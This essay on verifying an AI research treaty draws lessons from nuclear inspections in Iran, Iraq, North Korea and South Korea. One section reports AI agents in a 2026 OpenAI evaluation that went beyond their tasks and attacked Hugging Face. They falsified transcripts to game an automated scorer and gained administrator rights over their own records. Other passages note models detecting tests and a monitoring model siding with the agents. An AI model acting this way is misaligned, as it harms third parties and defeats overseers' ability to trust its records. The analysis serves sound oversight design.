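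The remixing pipes are harder to copy at an AI facility. The facility could delete every model after testing it, but the researchers would still know how they had made it.

Section T of the Iran nuclear deal permanently banned several kinds of work useful for designing a bomb, including "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices", as quoted in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*. The section did not mention the IAEA or explain how anyone would check compliance. Yukiya Amano, the agency's director general, said "Our tools are limited" in a September 2017 interview carried in VietNamNet's *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal*. Iran had promised declarations, safeguards or access elsewhere in the deal, but Amano saw no such promise in Section T.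 Russia argued that the agency had no authority over the section at all.

Blanc (2017), in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, thought critics were exaggerating this problem. The agency's August 2017 report listed Section T among the commitments being verified, and the agency reportedly believed that its ordinary inspection rights covered 90 to 95 percent of the verification. Its technical managers still wanted Iran to declare its past work and equipment as a baseline, and the countries in the deal to agree on exactly which equipment was suspicious. Amano said in November that a baseline would be very helpful, according to Manson (2017), in *U.N. Nuclear Agency Counters Trump Objections to Iran Deal*. Blanc doubted both ideas because he expected any Iranian declaration to be incomplete and misleading, and he warned that a precise list might in effect permit work just below its thresholds.

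Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* (2017), whose author had confronted foreign governments over Iran's nuclear activities, makes the best case for a flat ban. A government caught doing questionable centrifuge research can argue about its intentions or the project's scope, but any unapproved Section T work would be a violation, so the accuser would only have to show that it was happening. That still requires evidence, and a simulation leaves very little. The Institute for Science and International Security, which argued in 2024 that Iran had probably broken the ban, warned that such modelling is easy to disguise with a cover story.

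An AI licence needs both approaches. It could ban a few activities that have no acceptable use at the site, such as letting a model design the training of its successor, and cap everything else. Most banned AI experiments would resemble Section T simulations more than centrifuges, but AI inspectors would have the big advantage of already being in the building with a record of every program the machines ran.

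### What code, people and finished models can show

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. To work out why researchers ran a program, inspectors would also need documents, conversations and tests of the finished model.

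Inspectors could start with a list of approved training methods, like the whitelist in the 2025 draft. Together with replay, the list would let them confirm that a run used only familiar methods, but not that a new combination of those methods is harmless. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, was largely a new arrangement of parts that researchers already knew. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues quote, it cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. The list should therefore contain complete training recipes, because a list of individual methods would have allowed the transformer.

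A busy facility would produce far more code than inspectors could read. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests having an AI system screen all of it, along with experiment logs and research documents, and report only what bears on compliance. This could catch a new training algorithm hidden in a file with an innocuous name. Inspectors would have to make sure that the AI system received all the code and that the operator hadn't learned to fool it. They could test it by planting violations in the code. Similar software could screen requests to the facility's models, since a permitted model might be doing forbidden research, but users can disguise their requests.

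Researchers would also register each experiment before starting it. This would mainly prevent honest mistakes. It would also make cheating harder to excuse, because a forbidden experiment could go ahead only if the inspectorate had misjudged the plan or the operator had evaded the process. But nobody can reliably predict where research will lead, so an honest plan can still produce a dangerous result.

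Embedded auditors are probably the best source of evidence about purpose. They would spend their days with the research teams, reading the internal chat and going to meetings, while the resident inspectors watched the doors and machines. If a team licensed to study lie detection spends a meeting celebrating a model's mathematics scores, an auditor can ask why. One auditor for every ten researchers would mean five at a site with 50. Auditors would have to be good enough researchers to follow the discussion, which makes them expensive, and people would be more careful around them. A team that wanted to hide something could discuss it outside work. Monitoring software on work computers and secure rooms without personal phones would make this less convenient but wouldn't prevent it, and they would reduce privacy considerably.

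Operators could also regularly supply statements, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that no banned research was under way. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concedes that these would not stop a highly competent adversary. However, they take little effort to produce, and an employee who knew about a violation would have to lie in writing or refuse to sign.

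Interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down. The same paper suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee interviews, to protect the researcher from misconduct. The inspections in Iraq are a strong argument against that. Several Iraqis refused to talk to inspectors unless an official was present or they could tape the conversation, and Blix thought that interviews without either were the most credible. Three people who had refused gave private interviews shortly before his talks in Baghdad in February 2003, and these were informative. By the time the inspectors left in March, they had held only about 14 private interviews. Researchers at a licensed AI facility should agree to private interviews when they take the job, so that inspectors don't have to negotiate over each one.

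Inspectors could also test the finished model. If it performs much better than its declared size, data and training would suggest, somebody may have used an undeclared method. But forecasts of a model's performance are poor, and some models can now detect when they are being tested, so an unexpectedly high score is a reason to investigate, not proof of a violation. A normal score is even weaker evidence of compliance, because a forbidden experiment may fail, or researchers may learn something from it without improving that model.

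Code review would probably flag the new reinforcement learning method in the opening example. The team that quietly compared its settings would be much harder to catch, because its code would be legitimate. An auditor or a frank colleague would have the best chance of catching that team.

### An experiment that escaped its operator

In July 2026, an OpenAI experiment went far outside its limits, though no one at the company intended it to. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software, and it launched tens of thousands of them, each meant to work alone on a set task. About 1,200 began exchanging messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

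OpenAI brought in two staff members from METR, an AI evaluation organisation, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. The main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

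OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But there had been a warning on 4 July, when heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on an internal system. OpenAI paused some evaluations, fixed a weakness and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day, agents were exchanging messages again.

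The chemical treaty's purpose test would not have caught this, because it depends on what the owner intends, and OpenAI only meant to measure a skill. An AI licence therefore has to limit what an experiment does as well as its purpose. It could, for example, treat any contact with systems outside the test as a breach, even if no person ordered it.

The investigators had unusually good access for outsiders. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice, for six days on site in total. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers, and OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of computing for the analysis.

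The investigation also had serious limits. OpenAI had shut down the model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents, so the investigators could not run experiments on it. They could request data but not collect it from OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI set the dates they could examine. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the company's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues say they noted any omission important to their conclusions.

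*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* admits that its investigators worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their findings. A commenter on the forum version objected that no other industry would call such an arrangement independent, and wanted the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get. That criticism is fair, and a treaty could fix the problem by giving inspectors the right to choose their own dates and questions.

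### Keeping records out of the agents' reach

The agents had worked hard on ways to falsify, edit or delete their own transcripts, because they expected an automated scorer to read them. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries. Those the investigators found were all small trials and easy to spot, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

Agents could also have changed the messages before OpenAI copied them for the investigators. OpenAI says that by 19 July, the day before it made the copy, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the originals. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that any agent made a change that mattered, but they could not rule it out.

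A licence should therefore require a separate machine to record each experiment as it happens, in a form that neither the agents nor the researchers can alter. The machine should capture the commands that actually run and the outgoing traffic, because an agent's own transcript may be false from the start, and hashing it would not correct it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* similarly says that security controls must be independent of one another. It also says that the guardrails on OpenAI's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is encouraging about the technology, but it suggests that OpenAI was watching a dangerous experiment less closely than its ordinary customers.

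Inspectors who use a model to read transcripts also need to be able to trust it. The transcripts from the incident were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5 percent of the agents involved ran on. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. An inspectorate should use models from at least two other developers and have people check a random sample of their work.

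### Deciding an ambiguous case

Suppose a licence permits a study of how AI agents cooperate. Fifty copies of an approved model, each running on one H100, solve logic puzzles together. After a month, the researchers report that cooperation appears only near the end of each two-hour session. They ask for much longer sessions, and for a tool that would let the agents try harder problems by writing and running code.

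| Term | Approved | Requested |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 50 | 50 |
| Length of session | 2 hours | 72 hours |
| Tools | Text editor, shared notebook | The same, plus a tool for running code |
| Chip time per session | 100 chip-hours | 3,600 chip-hours |
| Changes to weights | None | None |

The request may be honest, but it would also give 50 AI agents three days and the means to work on better training methods. The compute rules wouldn't stop it. At full speed, 3,600 chip-hours is about 1.3 × 10²² operations, which is above the 2025 draft's approval level, but that level applies to training and the request is for inference.

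The inspectorate could decide in five steps.

1. Check whether the operator has already started. If it has, the sessions stop until the review is over, as Blix asked Iraq to stop its test flights. Starting early is a breach even if the change turns out to be harmless.
2. Compare the request with the registered plan. The model and the research question are the same, but the tools and the running time are different.
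3. Ask what the experiment could now produce. Agents that can run code could write and test training software, which would be banned research if the staff did it.
4. Ask whether the research question requires each change. The longer sessions follow directly from the finding. The code tool doesn't, since the researchers could simply write harder puzzles. Changing both at once would also make it difficult to tell which one had affected cooperation.
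5. Decide on each change separately, and write down the conditions and the reasons.

On these facts, the inspectorate should approve the longer sessions in stages, perhaps 8 hours, then 24, then 72. An auditor would read the shared notebook after each stage before allowing the next. Caution about time is justified because OpenAI's agents began their attack within three days of setting up their main message board. The inspectorate should refuse the code tool as requested but could offer a narrower one that runs short programs on an ordinary processor, with no network connection or access to the AI chips. If the researchers turn that down, an auditor should find out why.

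The inspectorate would also need a deadline for its decisions, or a rival government's inspectors could block research by never answering. Under the Iran deal, the Joint Commission aimed to review the design of a rebuilt reactor within three months, and Iran could start a formal dispute if it took longer. Three months is far too long for reviewing a change to an AI experiment. Three working days for a small change and two weeks for a large one seem more reasonable, with a quick appeal if the inspectorate misses the deadline. The operator should not be allowed to treat silence as approval.

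Six months later, the same team might ask for 100 agents, then for a slightly better model, then for a little network access. Each request could look small next to the one before. Inspectors should therefore compare every request with the original licence and require a new licence once the experiment no longer resembles the one they first approved.

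## Finding undeclared experiments and sites

A research team whose request has been refused could run the experiment somewhere else. Two or three people could rent an office across the road and install a couple of servers, and every record at the licensed facility would still be accurate. Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem in Iraq, North Korea, South Korea and Egypt, where scientists did unreported work near the work their governments had declared, sometimes in the same building.

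### The rest of the site at Tuwaitha

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre near Baghdad twice a year. They checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992), who led one of the later missions, recalled in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site.

Elsewhere at Tuwaitha, Iraqi engineers were learning to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that bombs need. Their main method separated the isotopes with large magnets. They began in 1982, and by 1991 they had produced 640 grams of uranium with an average enrichment of 7.2 percent. A new plant at Tarmiya had added 685 grams at 3 percent, according to the United Nations (1997). Both were far below the 93 percent that Iraq wanted. In *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium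 for Nuclear Weapons*, Albright (1997), a former inspector, counted at least five enrichment methods and put the cost at more than $1 billion.

Iraq even ran undeclared experiments at sites that inspectors visited. Its scientists processed unreported uranium in the fuel laboratory. They also extracted about five grams of plutonium from material they had irradiated in one of the two reactors, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of the inspectors' reports by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

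Inspectors found the programme only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council had given them much wider powers. In May 1991 the first team reached Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory. The team noticed an enormous electricity supply and many identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit that description. Experts who had worked on the magnet method for the American bomb project in the 1940s then studied the team's photographs. Meanwhile, reconnaissance pictures showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which were the magnets, near Tuwaitha as soon as the inspectors had left.

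A second team followed the magnets to a military camp, where Iraq kept it out for three days. By then the magnets had gone. When the inspectors got a new lead, they told nobody where they were going. Guards stopped them at the gate of another camp, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two colleagues chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment. On 7 July Iraq admitted to the programme and to nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported, according to Thorne.

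Iraq still hid a lot. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents. Inspectors learned that in August 1990 Iraq's leaders had ordered a crash programme to turn safeguarded reactor fuel into a bomb within six months. The inspectors had already searched the country for four years, with far stronger powers than any ordinary inspectorate has, when they learned this.

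### North Korea's plutonium samples

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. Its government said it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, in 1990, and showed inspectors less than 100 grams. The inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste.

The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same batch should match. North Korea's plutonium and waste didn't match each other, and neither matched the declared history of the fuel. The first inconsistencies emerged in July, about two months after inspections began, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The waste implied that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared, but the IAEA could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

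To find out, the agency wanted samples from two sites where it thought North Korea kept more waste. North Korea had allowed a brief visit to one of them in September 1992, but officials saw only what looked like a one-storey building. Later information indicated that the building also had a level below ground. In February 1993 the director general requested a special inspection, which can cover undeclared places. North Korea refused because the sites were military and the agency had used another country's intelligence to find them. In March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

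The samples exposed the false declaration quickly because North Korea had to hand over a physical product that contained evidence of its history. A replay can similarly expose a false training record, but it would not reveal a hidden run elsewhere.

### Small experiments in South Korea and Egypt

South Korea's hidden experiments were tiny, and the government said scientists had carried them out without its knowledge. Three of them appear in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004).

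| Experiment | Amount | Disclosed | What led to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment, 1979–81 | 700 g of natural uranium, barely enriched | October 2004 | Published information |
| Plutonium separation, 1982 | Less than 40 mg of plutonium, by South Korea's estimate | March 2004 | Particles in samples |
| Laser enrichment, 2000 | 200 mg of enriched uranium | August 2004 | A new duty to declare research |

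The plutonium experiment took place at a safeguarded reactor in Seoul. Scientists irradiated a small fuel assembly and dissolved it in April and May 1982. That May, South Korea's inventory still listed the assembly as in the reactor. In November 1997 the IAEA found two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium in samples from the reactor's hot cells, the shielded rooms for handling radioactive material. The sampling technique was new, so the agency was cautious about the result. More samples confirmed it in 2003, and South Korea admitted to the experiment in March 2004, almost 22 years after it took place.

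The laser experiment is closer to what could happen at a licensed AI facility. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had a legitimate project to separate isotopes of other metals, such as gadolinium. In 2000 about 14 of its scientists used the same kind of equipment on uranium, and only the institute's president had authorised it. They enriched the uranium to about 10 percent on average, with a peak of 77 percent. The institute did not tell its own ministry until June 2004 and seems to have thought it could hide such a small amount, according to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*. An AI team could likewise use an approved program with forbidden data.

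The IAEA found clues to undeclared experiments in papers that Egyptian nuclear researchers had published. Egypt had not reported that the researchers irradiated small samples of uranium and thorium between 1990 and 2003. Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority told the IAEA in 2004 that it lacked the power to control all nuclear material and activities in the country. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) called this "an explanation but not an excuse". An AI treaty would probably also depend on national offices to collect declarations, and those offices couldn't vouch for a defence ministry's laboratory without the power to search it.

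The IAEA's board shared the director general's serious concern about South Korea's undeclared experiments, although the quantities of material were not significant (IAEA, 2004). The 200 milligrams of enriched uranium contained less than a millionth of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb. A small AI experiment can matter much more, because a trial on a few chips may be enough to show that a new training method works.

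### The Additional Protocol

Before Iraq's programme came to light, inspectors mostly checked the nuclear material that states had declared. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an optional agreement for states. It requires a state that accepts it to declare research related to making nuclear fuel, even if no nuclear material is involved, and to describe every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit places other than those with declared material, normally with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already at a site can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice. They can also wipe surfaces with cloths and have a laboratory check the cloths for particles. Under these rules, an inspector at one of Tuwaitha's reactors could have asked to see Building 80, where several of the magnets stood from 1985.

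The protocol worked in South Korea, though slowly. The country had refused two requests to visit its laser centre, in December 2002 and April 2003. The protocol took effect in South Korea in February 2004. Inspectors got into the centre in March, but South Korea would not let them take samples until it had submitted its declaration. In August it submitted the declaration and admitted to the enrichment. By then it had dismantled the laboratories that had made about 154 kilograms of uranium metal in the 1980s, so the agency could no longer confirm the amount.

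South Korea's government was willing to correct the record once it knew about the experiments, whereas Iraq's government in 1991 would have filed a false declaration. The protocol is therefore better at exposing scientists who act without permission, or officials who would rather confess than lie in writing, than at exposing a state determined to hide its work.

An AI treaty could copy the wider declaration. The operator would report all its AI research, wherever it took place, including theory, small trials on ordinary computers, rented cloud computing and chip design. It would also describe every building on its campus. Resident inspectors should be able to enter those buildings without notice, because someone can delete a model or pocket a drive in much less than two hours.

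The sampling has no good equivalent in AI. In Seoul, particles were still there 15 years after the experiment. If someone runs an AI experiment on rented servers and then destroys the drives, there may be nothing left to find. Even in Iraq, where inspectors could arrive anywhere unannounced, the IAEA warned that its monitoring could not guarantee detecting work that was easy to hide, such as weapons studies on a computer. Albright agrees that the monitoring was not designed to find theoretical studies or small laboratory experiments, but thinks it was still a powerful deterrent. Most forbidden AI experiments would also be easy to hide, so inspectors would have to search for the electricity, chips and people that an experiment needs.

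### Electricity, satellites and chip sales

An H100, with its share of the server around it, uses about as much electricity as an average American home. The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates of what clusters of different sizes could do and how likely intelligence services are to find them. The times assume fairly efficient use of the chips.

| H100s | Power before cooling | Small trial (10²¹ FLOP) | Banned run (10²⁴ FLOP) | Chance of discovery |
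|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 kW | 18 hours | 2 years | Low |
| 100 | 125 kW | 3 hours | 4 months | Low below this size |
| 1,000 | 1.25 MW | 17 minutes | 12 days | Uncertain |
| 10,000 | 12.5 MW | Under 2 minutes | 28 hours | Probably high |

Satellites can photograph the cooling units and power lines of a 10,000-chip site, which would take months to build. A 100-chip site needs about as much power as a supermarket and could fit in a basement. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, which seems right. Their main concern is violations that use thousands of chips for months, but most small experiments would need far less.

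Electricity records might reveal somewhat smaller sites. At Tarmiya, the clue was an electricity supply that did not fit the declared use. Inspectors could look for similar mismatches in power companies' records. A warehouse that draws 125 kilowatts day and night would be worth a visit. But a careful violator would put the chips in a factory or an ordinary data centre, where nobody would notice another 125 kilowatts.

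Chip sales are probably the better lead. Iraq's uranium purchases show why the seller as well as the buyer should report each sale. Between 1979 and 1982 Iraq bought uranium from Portugal, Niger and Brazil. Portugal notified the IAEA of its shipments, and Iraq reported them too. Niger and Brazil had no duty to notify the agency. Iraq reported one of two shipments from Niger and none of those from Brazil. It later said it had received about 27,000 kilograms of uranium dioxide from Brazil but had no shipping papers. In 1994 the Brazilian government helped the agency confirm that the amount was 24,260 kilograms.

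Chip makers and server companies should therefore report every sale directly to the inspectorate. Inspectors could then look for buyers with no declared site, or for a company that orders 40 servers and registers 38. Such reports would work much better for new chips than for those sold before the treaty. Scher and colleagues want governments to track down the old chips too, since any that stayed hidden could be used for years. They doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

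### People who know

A hidden experiment needs researchers, and the best ones may already work at the licensed facility. Inspectors could compare the staff's time with the declared work. If fifty researchers each work 40 hours a week, and registered experiments, meetings and writing account for 1,700 of the 2,000 hours, the other 300 would be enough for seven or eight people to work full time on something else. But researchers also read, think and try ideas that fail, so a facility with nothing to hide would have many unexplained hours too. Inspectors might notice a team of eight missing every Thursday, but probably not two people working at weekends.

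The state could also use researchers who had never worked at the facility. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the most advanced AI research, so tracking them is at least conceivable. Groups that stay together are more informative than individuals. After the Gulf War, Iraq kept many of its nuclear weapons teams together in what one inspector called "unreal career fields", according to Albright. If six specialists in reinforcement learning left a licensed facility in the same month to join a shipping company, inspectors should ask what they were doing there. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse such tracking to oppress people. To reduce that risk, an inspectorate could track only people who had worked at a licensed facility, and only for a few years after they left.

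Publications helped expose the work in Egypt and one of the South Korean experiments. A sudden stop in publishing can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb. But researchers at a licensed AI facility would publish little even if they obeyed every rule, because their results might be dangerous. Inspectors would learn more by following the publications of people outside the facility, including former staff.

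Interviews could help inspectors find undeclared sites as well as understand declared experiments. Inspectors might ask five members of a team separately what each colleague did last month, where they met and which computers they used. It is hard to rehearse every detail of a false story, and a resident inspector can ask a follow-up question over lunch three weeks later. Former employees and technicians may be more candid than senior researchers. Baker and colleagues say that interviews are simple and have ample precedent, but note that their value depends on how well people can lie. Better lie detectors might help, though governments could also abuse them.

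The most valuable source might be someone who volunteers information. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 5 percent chance of reporting it in any given year, independently of the others. With 14 people, as in the South Korean laser experiment, the chance that at least one would report it within four years is 94 percent. With five people and one year, it is 23 percent. None of the 14 people in the South Korean case is known to have reported the experiment. Perhaps they thought it was harmless, did not know that it broke the rules or did not know whom to tell. People in a close team also influence each other, so their decisions are not really independent.

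Training could fix some of this. Every employee at a licensed facility should know which experiments are forbidden and how to reach an inspector privately. Fear of punishment is harder to address. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. Hussein Kamel returned to Iraq six months after he defected and was killed within days. An AI treaty would need to offer whistleblowers and their families a new home abroad and enough money to replace a career that may pay millions of dollars. It should also make punishing a whistleblower a separate violation. A state could still threaten relatives whom the treaty can't reach, so Baker and colleagues are right to be unsure how well such programmes would work.

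### Challenge inspections in the 2025 draft

Inspectors with a good lead need access to the building. The 2025 draft provides for challenge inspections, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 a year in each country. The draft's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and the council's only members at first would be the United States and China.

This gives each of them a veto over inspections on its own territory. Under the chemical treaty, by contrast, only a three-quarters vote can stop an inspection. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to rely heavily on their own intelligence. A veto would also look suspicious, but a government with something to hide would probably prefer suspicion to discovery. It would be better to leave the inspected country out of the vote. The inspectorate's head should also be able to start an inspection, as the IAEA's director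 general did in North Korea, because governments have been reluctant to request inspections under the chemical treaty.

The limit of 20 inspections seems reasonable as protection against harassment, but inspectors would have to choose sites carefully. If intelligence services listed 100 equally suspicious buildings and one held a hidden cluster, 20 inspections would have a one-in-five chance of finding it. Inspectors could save their visits for places where two kinds of evidence suggest a hidden cluster, such as an unexplained chip order and an unexplained electricity bill.

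Twenty-four hours is enough time to hide a small site. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, which two strong people with a van could remove in an afternoon. Nobody could remove 1,250 servers in 24 hours, and even if someone did, the cooling equipment and power supply would remain. Challenge inspections would therefore work best against large sites, which are also the easiest to find by other means. For small sites, inspectors should arrive without notice, as they did at the second camp in Iraq. States would be much less willing to accept unannounced inspections at military bases, so the treaty might have to limit them to civilian buildings.

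### When weights or methods leave the facility

The estimates for hidden clusters apply to a violator who has to train a model from scratch. Someone who has taken weights from the licensed facility can skip that step. The 400-gigabyte model from the earlier example fits in the memory of a single server with eight H100s. With two servers, a team could add 10²¹ FLOP of fine-tuning in less than a day, and neither satellite imagery nor power company data would reveal it.

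Inspectors have a much better chance of stopping weights from leaving a facility than of finding them later. They could also have the operator build a secret mark into each model, such as an unusual answer to an obscure question. If a suspicious model turned up elsewhere, they could test it for the mark. A thief might remove the mark with further training, and the test would be useless against a model that stayed hidden.

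Methods are even harder to contain, since a researcher can memorise them. If the licensed facility discovers a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, and someone passes it to a secret laboratory with 100 chips, that laboratory could do what would have taken 1,000 chips before. By the estimates in the table, intelligence services might find a site with 1,000 chips but would probably miss one with 100. The licence should therefore forbid research on ways to train models with less computation unless there is an exceptionally good reason. Where such research goes ahead, very few people should know the complete method.

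Even without a leak, hidden sites would become more dangerous as training needed less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, as it has been doing, a model that now takes 16 H100s two years to train will take the same chips 27 days in three years' time. Keeping the same protection would mean lowering the limit on undeclared clusters from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and less than 1 after three. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

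The draft's ban on most training research is meant to slow this decline. If it works, inspectors might have many years before small clusters become a serious threat. But a single breakthrough as large as the transformer would shorten that time by about two years, and inspectors might not learn of it if it happened at a site they hadn't found.

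## Letting inspectors in without giving away secrets

An operator that obeys every rule still has good reasons to keep inspectors out. Someone has to examine the code to confirm that a training run used only approved methods, and a rival government would pay a great deal for that code. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this kind of problem has prevented a substantial share of the arms control agreements that would have benefited both sides.

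### Why rivals can want a deal and not get one

Rivals that agree to stop arming both save money. Each may fear that the other will cheat, but a state could remove that fear by letting the other side look wherever it liked. Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model to explain why states so seldom do this. In the model, one state may arm in secret while a rival watches for signs of it. The first state does better by complying if

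δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is what the state expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors notice an effort that hasn't succeeded yet. S is the value the deal creates, which the rival can offer as a reward and withdraw. G is the gain from successful cheating, k is the cost of trying, and δ is the discount factor for future periods, slightly below 1.

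Suppose S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and δ is close to 1. If a secret effort has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, τ has to be about one-third to deter it, rising to almost nine-tenths if the chance is 20 percent. A weapon that a state can develop quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring. Forbidden AI experiments are an extreme case, since 1,024 H100s could finish a small trial in 16 minutes.

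The model also has an upper limit on access. Inspectors may learn things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race, such as where a base is weakest. If they learn too much, their government does better by attacking or racing than by keeping the deal. The inspected state foresees this, so it refuses. A deal is therefore possible only if the access needed to deter cheating is safe to give. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always agree on enough of them, however tempting it was to cheat.

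The history fits the model fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the shipyard. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them. British stocks of war material were dangerously low, and ministers feared that if inspectors revealed what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

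In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on the same terms. The INF Treaty instead kept inspectors at the factory gates. A sensor at the Votkinsk factory could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this figure doesn't show how much of the spending this trade-off caused. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) thinks the obstacles to nuclear verification have been mainly political, both at home and abroad. Coe and Vaynman's answer is that only very intrusive inspections would reassure politicians who distrust a deal, and the other side won't accept those. If so, a better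 instrument can make the politics easier, as the missile sensor did.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), which considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs, argues that improvements in AI analysis would help inspectors both detect violations and infer secrets from the same data. For example, a year of power readings might today show only that some chips were training a model. In three years, inspectors with better software might work out from the same file how large the model was and how often the run had crashed, and the operator would have no way to take the file back.

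Daley also recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if it covered large data centres but left out research.

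### Spies among the inspectors

Iraq in the 1990s is the clearest warning that inspections can expose secrets unrelated to their purpose. UNSCOM, the UN commission that ran the inspections until 1998, wanted to search Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were big enough to hide weapons work. It also had to investigate the Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him from assassins. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him.

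According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA infiltrated the UN inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In January 1999, American officials acknowledged to reporters that spies had worked undercover as inspectors.

Saddam's government recorded its own meetings, and on the tapes officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq obstructed inspectors almost entirely at sites connected with Saddam's security. Senior people in Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, though Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not threatened Saddam's security, Iraq would have accepted them in full and avoided the 2003 war. That is hard to know, because some American officials wanted Saddam gone whatever weapons he had.

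UNSCOM borrowed most of its inspectors from governments, which usually kept paying them. The commission that replaced it employed its inspectors directly. An AI inspectorate should do the same, and should be wary of engineers on loan from national AI institutes, even though they would be the easiest to find. It could still accept tips from intelligence services, as the IAEA does, but should give them nothing in return.

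### What a licensed facility would want to hide

| Secret | How inspectors might see it | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Replaying a training run | Run the model or train it further |
| Training methods | Reading code or attending meetings | Get more ability from the same chips |
| Security weaknesses | Tracing cables and testing cameras | Break in later |
| User data | Checking training data or a model's answers | Blackmail people or learn companies' plans |
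| Dangerous findings | Reading experiment results | Repeat the experiment at a hidden site |

Weapons inspections in Iraq risked revealing where Saddam Hussein slept, a secret unrelated to the weapons themselves. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be hardest to arrange at sites that hold many such unrelated secrets. Harack and colleagues therefore recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A licensed facility should not be next to a military laboratory or let government agencies use its servers.

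That would help with unrelated secrets, but inspectors at a licensed facility often need to check the secret itself. A missile inspector could measure the length of a rocket stage without learning how to build the rocket, but an inspector who reads a new training method closely enough to judge it has probably learned how to use it.

Showing an inspector dangerous findings is a risk even if the inspector comes from a friendly country with no AI industry. The ban exists partly to keep dangerous methods from spreading, and any inspector who understands one could sell it.

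### Managed access and information barriers

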